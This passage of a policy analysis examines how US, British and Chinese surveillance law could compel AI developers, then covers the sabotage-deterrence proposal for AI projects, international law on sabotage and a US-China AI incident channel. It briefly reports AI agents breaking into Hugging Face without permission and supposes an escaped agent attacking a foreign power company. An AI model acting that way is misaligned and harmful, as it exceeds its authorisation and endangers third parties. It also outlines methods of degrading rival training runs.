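A later case at Yahoo suggests that a secret order might make a company change its own software. Reuters reported in October 2016, citing former employees, that Yahoo had built software the year before to scan all its customers' incoming email for something American intelligence wanted. Yahoo's security staff found the software and at first thought hackers had planted it. The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Yahoo was obeying an individual FISA Court order and had adapted a filter it already used against spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the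 Reuters report misleading, and the order has never become public. AI developers also run automated filters over conversations, to catch people who ask for help with weapons or hacking. If the press accounts of Yahoo are right, the government might ask a developer to make a similar change, and the developer might not tell its own security team.

### National security letters

The FBI can demand some records without going to court by issuing a national security letter. The records must be relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. A letter can require a telephone or internet company to identify a customer and supply records of whom the customer contacted, or require a bank to provide financial records. The FBI cannot use one to obtain the content of messages. According to ODNI, the FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025.

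A national security letter usually comes with a ban on disclosure. To impose the ban, an FBI official only has to certify that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life. The company may tell its lawyer and the employees who need to know, and since 2015 it has been able to make the FBI justify the ban to a judge. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004. He could not say so publicly until 2010, and he did not win the right to describe everything the FBI had asked for until 2015.

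American companies may publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in wide ranges. A company can, for example, report receiving between 0 and 249 in six months, which does not show whether it received any. A national security letter might require an AI developer to disclose who paid for an account and when they used it, but not what they typed.

### Which companies the government can compel

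Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024 the term covered telephone companies, services that let users send messages, public providers of computer storage or processing, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. The FISA Court ruled in 2022 that an unnamed company fell outside the definition, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. The New York Times reported in April 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the dispute concerned a data centre used for cloud computing.

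Congress widened the definition that month to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). It made exceptions for places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The definition also covers a provider's employees, custodians and agents, so in theory the government could serve an order on a single engineer.

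Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702 at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change reached "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The Justice Department says it applies the new wording only to the kinds of service the court had excluded, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which describes a study by the oversight board's staff. Both statements can be true, because Goitein was describing what the law allows and the department was describing what it currently does. A later attorney general could apply the full definition without asking Congress.

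A data centre that rents computers to an AI developer almost certainly qualifies now, because it has access to equipment that stores communications. It is probably close to the case Congress had in mind. The government could send a directive to the data centre's owner, and the developer might never hear about it.

A developer that offers a chatbot to the public very probably qualifies too. It processes and stores users' text on its own computers, which fits the storage and processing part of the definition even without the 2024 change. The developer could argue that it is not a messaging service because users are not sending messages to another person, but the storage and processing part would still apply. A company that trained models for itself and served no outside users would have a better case for being exempt, although it might count as a provider of its employees' email.

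### What an order could obtain from an AI developer

Foreign users' conversations with a chatbot are the easiest material for the government to obtain. A scientist in Shanghai or Paris who asks an American chatbot to fix her training code may reveal what her laboratory is building and where it is stuck. American developers try to block users in China, but some gain access through intermediaries. The scientist's account could serve as a selector, just as an email address does.

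AI companies are also less able than some messaging services to protect their users with encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the messaging company has nothing readable to hand over. A chatbot, however, has to process the user's words in readable form to answer. The developer can delete conversations quickly or run the model on hardware that its own staff cannot inspect, but if it keeps readable logs, a directive can require it to hand them over.

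The developer's internal messages have more protection. Most of its employees are Americans or work in the United States, so the agencies may not target them under Section 702. An agency could target a French researcher at the company's London office, because she is a foreigner abroad, though it would have to show that she was likely to have intelligence covered by a certification. It could not target her to read the messages of a particular colleague in San Francisco. But if it targeted her for a legitimate reason, it would also collect any messages she exchanged with that colleague, and the FBI could search them later.

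Section 702 is poorly suited to obtaining an American developer's model weights. The law is aimed at what foreigners abroad say and store, while the weights belong to an American company and normally sit on computers it controls. If a foreign AI company stores its weights with an American cloud provider, the company could be the target and the provider would have to help, provided that the weights counted as foreign intelligence under a certification. A state laboratory's weights probably would, but a private company such as Mistral does not clearly fall under any of the four subjects on ODNI's list. No public document shows the government using Section 702 to obtain anyone's weights.

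### The lapse of Section 702 and the unpublished opinion

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and in 2026 Congress did not renew it in time. Lawmakers passed two short extensions in April after longer ones failed. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. Democrats had refused to support renewal while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

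Collection continued after the lapse because the FISA Court had approved a new certification on 17 March 2026, and the law allows existing orders and directives to run until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies keep their protection from lawsuits in the meantime and may still contest a directive, but the FISA Court can still hold them in contempt for disobeying one. In support, it cites the 2008 ruling against Yahoo, which concerned directives that outlived the Protect America Act.

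The government nevertheless worries that companies will stop cooperating. Some telephone carriers warned before Section 702 lapsed that they might stop collecting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). In November Jay Clayton, by then the DNI, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted the law renewed soon so that internet companies would not start refusing to cooperate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

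The court's opinion of 17 March remains secret, but the press has reported parts of it. An analyst could search the database broadly and then filter the results to show only the messages of one participant, who might be American. The New York Times reported in April that the court considered this filtering a separate search and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The agencies had not been getting the approvals or keeping the records that the law requires for searches about Americans. The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing.

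The law required the DNI and the attorney general to release the opinion, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September, but they did not. On 26 October, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, two Democratic senators, demanded that the administration publish the opinion and name the officials responsible for the delay. The government still had not published it at the start of December.

The opinion affects how far the official figures can be trusted. The oversight board's staff found that the FBI followed the search rules 98.5% of the time, and the FBI now records each use of the filter as a separate search. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that auditors could not have checked earlier uses if agencies did not log them. The steep fall in reported searches since 2022 may therefore overstate the real decline,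 and outsiders cannot tell by how much without reading the opinion.

Congress had not renewed the law by early December. Senator Mark Warner said that renewal would pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, pointed out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding Section 702 to the defence bill without a separate debate. Negotiators were still working on that bill around 2 December, and party leaders were reportedly considering merging it with a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

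If Congress does nothing, the certification will expire on about 17 March 2027. The government would then generally have to show probable cause for each target under the traditional FISA procedure. It could probably do so for an engineer at a Chinese military laboratory, but for one at a private company such as DeepSeek it would need evidence of a link to the state. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order could authorise agencies to collect more abroad, but it probably could not compel private companies to assist, as Section 702 did.

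### Britain: notices that require a company to change its product

Unlike Section 702, British law expressly lets ministers order a company to keep its product open to surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or maintain the means of handing over data. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. An agency still needs a separate warrant to read a particular person's messages.

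Before issuing a notice, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical difficulty and the number of users affected. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioner checks whether the home secretary could properly conclude that the notice was necessary and proportionate. This leaves the home secretary some latitude, because courts in such reviews usually ask whether a decision was lawful and reasonable rather than whether they would have made it themselves.

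The company may ask the home secretary to review the notice. A technical board and a judicial commissioner advise on the review. Since an amendment in 2024, the company may not make changes during the review that would reduce the government's existing access. It also needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025. The Home Office ordered the company to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud storage, including backups, so that Apple cannot read it. The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February, citing people familiar with it, and said it applied to users worldwide. Apple would neither confirm nor deny the report. Two weeks later, the company stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain without saying why, and said it had never built a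 backdoor and never would.

Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and confirmed that Apple was suing the home secretary over a technical capability notice. It would not say whether press reports about the notice were accurate.

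Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told members of Congress that neither the British government nor Apple had informed her of the order before newspapers reported it. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. The Home Office would not comment on individual notices. The Financial Times report is more than a year old, and the British government may have changed or withdrawn the second notice since then.

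Britain may well be able to serve a similar notice on an AI developer. The act applies to telecommunications operators, but it defines them broadly enough to include services that help people create, manage or store communications over a network. A chatbot that keeps its users' conversations arguably does this. A notice could stop the developer from moving to sealed hardware by requiring it to preserve its ability to read those conversations, but a notice would be poorly suited to obtaining model weights.

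The act also provides for national security notices, which suit broader requests. With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can use one to make an operator provide services that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively. That wording might cover giving GCHQ special access to a model. A minister may not use a notice to avoid needing a warrant. No British order to an AI developer is publicly known.

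### China: a general duty to help

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days in detention, and criminal charges in serious cases.

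Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires. In a 2018 declaration to the US Federal Communications Commission on behalf of the telecommunications company Huawei, two partners at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make Huawei plant backdoors or spyware in its equipment. The words "in accordance with law" support a narrow reading, since they suggest that an agency's power must come from a more specific rule. The law also requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

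Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that this analysis wrongly assumed the Chinese government would feel bound by a lawyer's reading of the statute. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, agreed that Western politicians read too much into Article 7. But he argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) that the wording could not settle whether Chinese companies were safe to deal with.

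Clarke and Daum are more convincing than Huawei's lawyers on what would happen in practice. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in 2019 that he would refuse to harm his customers, but a Chinese company would find it very hard to keep refusing. The law lets it complain to the agency's superiors or to other official bodies, but does not require a judge to approve a request, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both the courts and the intelligence agencies. Regulators can also hurt a company without using intelligence law. In November 2020, they halted the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them.

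Still, no published Chinese order or court decision is known to show an agency using Article 7 to make an AI company hand over data or alter a model.

A Chinese agency could seek DeepSeek's help whether or not a chatbot counts as a communications service. It could ask for foreign users' conversations, which the company's privacy policy says it stores in China, or for its engineers' advice on an American model. DeepSeek's weights would be less valuable to the agency, because the company publishes them for its main models. A request to alter the next model before publication would be more worrying for foreign users, who might run the altered version on their own computers and assume that this kept them safe.

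### Who approves, who can object and who finds out

| Order | Who approves it | How the company can contest it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive (US) | The attorney general and the DNI, under rules that the FISA Court approves each year | In the FISA Court, in secret | Yearly totals of targets, but seldom the companies' names |
| National security letter (US) | A senior FBI official | In an ordinary federal court, which can also lift the ban on disclosure | Yearly totals, and a few letters after long delays |
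| Technical capability notice (Britain) | The home secretary and a judicial commissioner | Through a review by the home secretary, or in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Usually nothing, unless someone leaks the notice or the tribunal reveals a case |
| Request under the National Intelligence Law (China) | The intelligence agency | By complaining to official bodies, with no independent court | Nothing, as far as is known |

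Britain has the strictest approval process for individual orders to companies, since a judge must approve each notice. In the United States, the FISA Court approves the rules for hundreds of thousands of targets at once, and no judge approves a national security letter in advance. But the United States publishes much more about how often it uses its powers. Companies in both countries can take the government to court, though Yahoo's experience suggests that a company with a serious argument may still lose, and may have to comply while it appeals.

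The United States and Britain differ most from China in what a company can do when it objects to a secret order. In Britain, Apple could withdraw a feature, sue a minister and rely on a tribunal to confirm that the lawsuit existed. Customers could also tell from the withdrawal that something had happened, although Apple could not explain what. A Chinese developer that tried the same would be challenging the state that licenses its products, and it would have no independent judge to turn to.

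In all three countries, the people whose data a company hands over are the least likely to find out about the order. Even a friendly government may not know about it. Google told Wyden's office in 2025 that if it had received a British technical capability notice, it could not say so. An American AI developer with users in London could therefore be under a British order that it is not allowed to describe to Congress.

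## Sabotage abroad: Stuxnet and the proposal to deter AI projects

The best-documented case of governments secretly sabotaging another state's technology is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cited it as a precedent for what states could do to each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that the threat of such sabotage could deter any country from trying to dominate the others through AI.

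### What Stuxnet did to Natanz

Natanz used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, at higher purity, for bombs. Iran said its programme was peaceful, but the American and Israeli governments did not believe it. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in June 2012 that President Bush began the operation in 2006 because he wanted an alternative to accepting an Iranian bomb or going to war. The NSA and an Israeli intelligence unit developed the software together, partly so that Israel would feel less need to bomb the plant. Barack Obama continued the operation when he took office.

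Neither government has officially admitted responsibility, and Sanger relied largely on officials he did not name. His account gained some support in 2016, when James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI during a leak investigation about his conversations with Sanger and another reporter. The United States therefore very likely took part. If the CIA ran a similar operation today, the president would have to sign a finding first.

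The operation also seems to have needed a human agent, because the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. In 2019 Yahoo News reported, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get the software into the plant. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear programme and failed because it could not reach the most important computers.

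The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, made it in December 2010 from UN inspectors' reports, which suggested Iran had replaced that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran had nearly 9,000 installed at the time, fewer than half of them in use. Sanger's sources gave a similar number but dated the loss to the summer of 2010, so the two accounts don't fully support each other. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

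Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and the oil company Chevron later said it had found the software on its network. Few of these computers were harmed, because the software did damage only on systems that matched its target. But the spread exposed the operation. A security firm in Belarus found the software in June 2010, and within months independent researchers had worked out that its target was probably Iran's nuclear programme.

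People still disagree about how long the operation delayed Iran. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that it had achieved little and might have helped Iran, which produced more enriched uranium in that period and learned where its security was weak. By late 2013 Natanz had nearly twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. The inspectors' figures are better evidence than an estimate from officials with an interest in the operation's success, and they fit a delay of months better than a delay of two years. But nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded if its machines had kept working.

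Iran also learned to retaliate. In 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with cyberattacks on American banks that had begun in late 2011. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States openly bombed Natanz. The earlier sabotage may have gained time, but Iran had not given up enrichment.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at almost all intellectual work, and it depends on four claims:

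- A state that builds superintelligence threatens the survival of every other state.
- Rival states can see such a project coming.
- They can disable it before it succeeds.
- Because each state knows this, none will make the attempt.

The authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. At the bottom, intelligence agencies spy on a rival's project. If that isn't enough, an insider or a hacker secretly degrades the training run. The next step is a cyberattack that the victim would notice, for instance on a data centre or its power supply. Missile or bomb attacks on data centres come after that, though the authors think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

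Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare this to analysts writing about mutual assured destruction without calling for nuclear war. But their paper also recommends that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, and it suggests measuring progress by the number of serious unpatched software flaws that could be used against a major project. An intelligence agency that followed this advice would collect such flaws and keep them secret from the companies that could fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prepare for sabotage so that they rarely have to carry it out.

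### How much a rival's superintelligence would threaten others

Hendrycks and colleagues think other states would be in danger whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI. An uncontrolled AI could threaten everyone, while a state that kept control might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, or power that no other state could resist. For example, a superintelligence might find a way to locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher. Its owner could then destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

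Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether building advanced AI first would bring so much power that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it would not, they point out, the losers might eventually catch up, and coming second would be much less frightening.

Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe than on which side is right. A government that expects a rival to gain total power has a motive for sabotage even if its fear is mistaken. A state could therefore also reduce the danger by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States do so by showing that it would not use advanced AI to trample other countries. The paper argues that this option deserves comparison with others, such as deliberately keeping the great powers' AI capabilities in balance, but does not claim that it is the best.

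Today's leaders probably don't see AI in these terms. After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said they had not spent much time on AI, and that most of what they did say concerned his decision to rename it "super intelligence", according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Leaders don't always reveal their fears in public, but these remarks suggest Trump does not believe that a rival's training run could end his country's independence.

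### Seeing the project in time

Satellites can photograph the large data centres that train frontier models, and spies can try to learn what is happening inside. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

Senator Warner sounded less confident in 2025, when he complained about the agencies' poor access to Chinese technology companies. Foreign spies may find it easier to work inside American developers, in which case China could learn more about American projects than the United States learns about Chinese ones.

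Rivals also cannot tell what a data centre is doing just by seeing it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that rivals must detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the level that others will tolerate. Rivals may have months of warning if a dangerous capability requires a huge new training run, but almost none if a developer can reach it with a little extra training of an existing model. Barnett and Scher add that breakout could be very quick, even with limited computing power, once AI systems can do AI research.

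Another difficulty is that a developer has to protect its model weights from terrorists and criminals, but deterrence works only if foreign intelligence agencies can still get in, see how far the project has advanced and damage it if necessary. Barnett and Scher leave open whether security will settle at that level. A company can't easily design security that stops criminals but not Chinese intelligence, and it has no commercial reason to try.

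Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should not have to rely on spying. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, which a rival may prefer to being sabotaged. Because human inspectors might steal trade secrets, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits. They admit that this is speculative. Rivals would also have to trust the inspecting system, which an intelligence agency would have reason to tamper with.

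### Whether the damage would last

If a saboteur ruins a training run, the developer loses time and money but keeps its chips, its engineers and probably an earlier saved copy of the model, so it can start again with better security. Iran recovered in much the same way, although it had to replace physical machines. To hold a project back for years, a saboteur would need to succeed repeatedly against a victim that learned from each attempt. Barnett and Scher warn that saboteurs could eventually run out of methods that work.

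Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. They expect important AI projects to become harder to attack, partly because developers can use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. If secret sabotage stopped working, a state that still wanted to stop a rival might be left with missile strikes, which would make deterrence much more dangerous.

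Hendrycks and colleagues answer that no state could make a large project safe. Data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Spies and hackers might still get in once it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

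Much of this answer concerns physical attack, so it partly supports the critics' point. If the best reason to think a project will remain vulnerable is that missiles can reach it, deterrence depends on a willingness to fire missiles at a nuclear power. The argument about insiders is stronger, because even a fortified laboratory needs people who understand the training run, and one of them may be open to bribery or blackmail.

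Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. According to the proposal, training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur good cover. But a developer that blames a software bug has no reason to fear its rivals. To deter others, a state must make it known that it is willing to sabotage AI projects, even if it hides each attack. Developers might then start blaming foreign spies for ordinary failures.

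### Red lines, misjudgement and the will to act

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. The nuclear rule was fairly simple, because it is hard to launch a nuclear attack gradually. AI projects advance gradually, and the same data centre can train a dangerous model one month and run a customer service chatbot the next. Barnett and Scher say that a red line must be clear, possible to monitor and connected to something the other side wants to prevent. One example they suggest is training a model that reaches a set level of skill in cyberattacks. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training, and by then the developer may already have crossed the line.

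Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their ladders of escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want to keep AI chips away from reckless governments and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These are sensible ways to limit the harm if deterrence fails. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say exactly which projects a state should attack, and mostly leave each government to judge what it finds unacceptable.

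Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how that judgement could go wrong. Suppose one country begins to hide its most advanced work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most powerful system yet. If the rival fires missiles at the data centre to show that its threats are real, the two countries could come close to nuclear war. They add that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't.

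Leaders might also decide that an attack is too risky. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. This supports their claim that governments consider such attacks, but the outcome weakens their argument. John F. Kennedy's administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success, and in September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month. The United States let a hostile government acquire nuclear weapons even though China could not yet have retaliated with any.

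The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, and an AI project looks much like ordinary business. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Secret sabotage is easier to imagine, because a leader can deny it. Barnett and Scher cite as precedents American and Israeli sabotage in Iran, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea. None of those targets could have retaliated with a nuclear attack as large as the United States or China could launch today.

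Critics disagree about whether the plan is worth attempting despite these problems. Barnett and Scher, whose institute wants an international halt to frontier AI development, rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided. They think deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation, but so could an unrestrained race, and slower progress would leave more time to make AI safe. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves don't want the standoff to last decades. They hope it will push states towards inspections and eventually a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence.

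"Superintelligence Strategy" claimed in 2025 that its theory of deterrence already described the position of the AI superpowers. Companies in the United States and China have since built more capable models, and neither government is known to have sabotaged the other's projects or publicly threatened to. Perhaps no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, but in that case nobody has tested the theory in the situation it describes. On the present evidence, a government could plausibly use secret sabotage to gain some time, but it is not believable that the threat of sabotage would create a stable balance that stops AI projects altogether.

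### What international law says about sabotage

A presidential finding does not change the United States' obligations to other countries. Three rules of international law matter for sabotage in peacetime.

States must respect each other's sovereignty, their authority over their own territory, but governments disagree about how this applies to computers. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and does not by itself forbid particular cyber operations. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack with effects on French territory may breach its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial 2017 study by a group of legal experts, broadly supports the French view where an operation causes physical damage or stops equipment from working. Corrupting a training run might do neither, because the computers would still work perfectly while producing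 a bad model.

States also may not use coercion to intervene in each other's affairs. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over its support for the Contras, the International Court of Justice said this rule protects matters that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. Sabotage that aims to force a government to abandon its AI programme would probably break the rule. Lawyers could dispute whether the rule covers sabotage that the victim never notices, because it is hard to say that a government was coerced by pressure it did not know about. The rule would also be harder to apply to an attack on a private company that the targeted state neither owned nor directed.

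Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter sets the strictest rule, prohibiting the threat or use of force against another state. A cyberattack can count as force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) treats Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment, and reports that some in its expert group thought the attack serious enough to give Iran a right of self-defence. A cyberattack that only spoils an AI model is less likely to qualify as force, however expensive the model was.

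Article 2(4) covers threats as well as the use of force, which creates a problem for deterrence. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so would a threat to carry it out. A government that publicly threatened to bomb any data centre training a superintelligence could therefore break the law even if it never attacked, unless the bombing would have been lawful.

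| Action against a foreign AI project | Probable legal position in peacetime |
|---|---|
| Reading its staff's messages | No general international ban, but a crime under local law |
| Secretly spoiling a training run | Arguably a breach of sovereignty, and perhaps unlawful intervention |
| Destroying its power or cooling equipment by cyberattack | Probably a use of force |
| Bombing its data centre | A use of force, and unlawful without self-defence or Security Council approval |

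A state that wanted to justify an attack would probably claim self-defence. That right applies when an armed attack has happened or, on a widely held view, is about to. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the finished system might help with one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and said it was preventing a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A government could instead plead necessity, arguing that a rival was about to lose control of a dangerous system. But it would have to show that the danger was grave and imminent and that there was no other way to prevent it, and most lawyers do not accept necessity as an excuse for using force.

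Spying is different because no treaty generally forbids it in peacetime and almost every government does it. It also leaves the target's equipment working and its government free to make its own choices. The United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on some forms of it. Their 1972 treaty on missile defences barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to check compliance. A spy can still go to prison under the laws of the country where he is caught, and a particular method may be unlawful even if spying in general isn't. For example, if an intelligence agency damages a foreign computer while copying its files, the damage may breach that country's sovereignty.

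These rules are hard to enforce against a secret operation, because the victim must first discover the sabotage and then show who was responsible. They matter more once the operation is exposed, because a state that can show a clear breach is more likely to win allies' support and may be entitled to take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

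American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss one of the dangers the critics describe, that one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced an agreement.

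The U.S. and Chinese governments described their agreement in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese statement uses "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

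Neither statement defined an incident, explained how the channel would work or named the agencies that would use it, VietNamNet reported. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent called it a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

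Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

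Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that one likely reason for an alert through the US-China channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission. This has already happened within the United States, where agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected alerts to be for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot warn the other about incidents it does not know about.

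If an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect the NSA. A quick telephone call from Washington to warn Beijing, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. But the warning would be believable only if Washington did not also pass off real attacks as accidents.

The channel would be much less useful for secret sabotage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that possible incidents include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. But a government that had corrupted a rival's training run would not report it, and the victim might think the run had failed on its own. Even a victim that suspected sabotage could not ask about it without telling the main suspect which project had failed and how badly.

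## The NSA's access to frontier models since June 2026

In June 2026 Donald Trump signed two documents that gave the NSA an open role in testing and protecting American AI models. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, created a voluntary system for testing models that are unusually good at hacking. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June, directed the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, help companies protect their models and collect more information about AI abroad.

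The White House acted after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not want to release it to the public yet. In April Anthropic gave it to a limited group of approved organisations and briefed senior officials. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mythos had alarmed governments, banks and utilities and helped push the White House towards a formal review of new models. Trump cancelled a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he later signed lets developers decide whether to take part.

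### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. In the same period, they had to design a framework of procedures under which developers could bring their models to the government.

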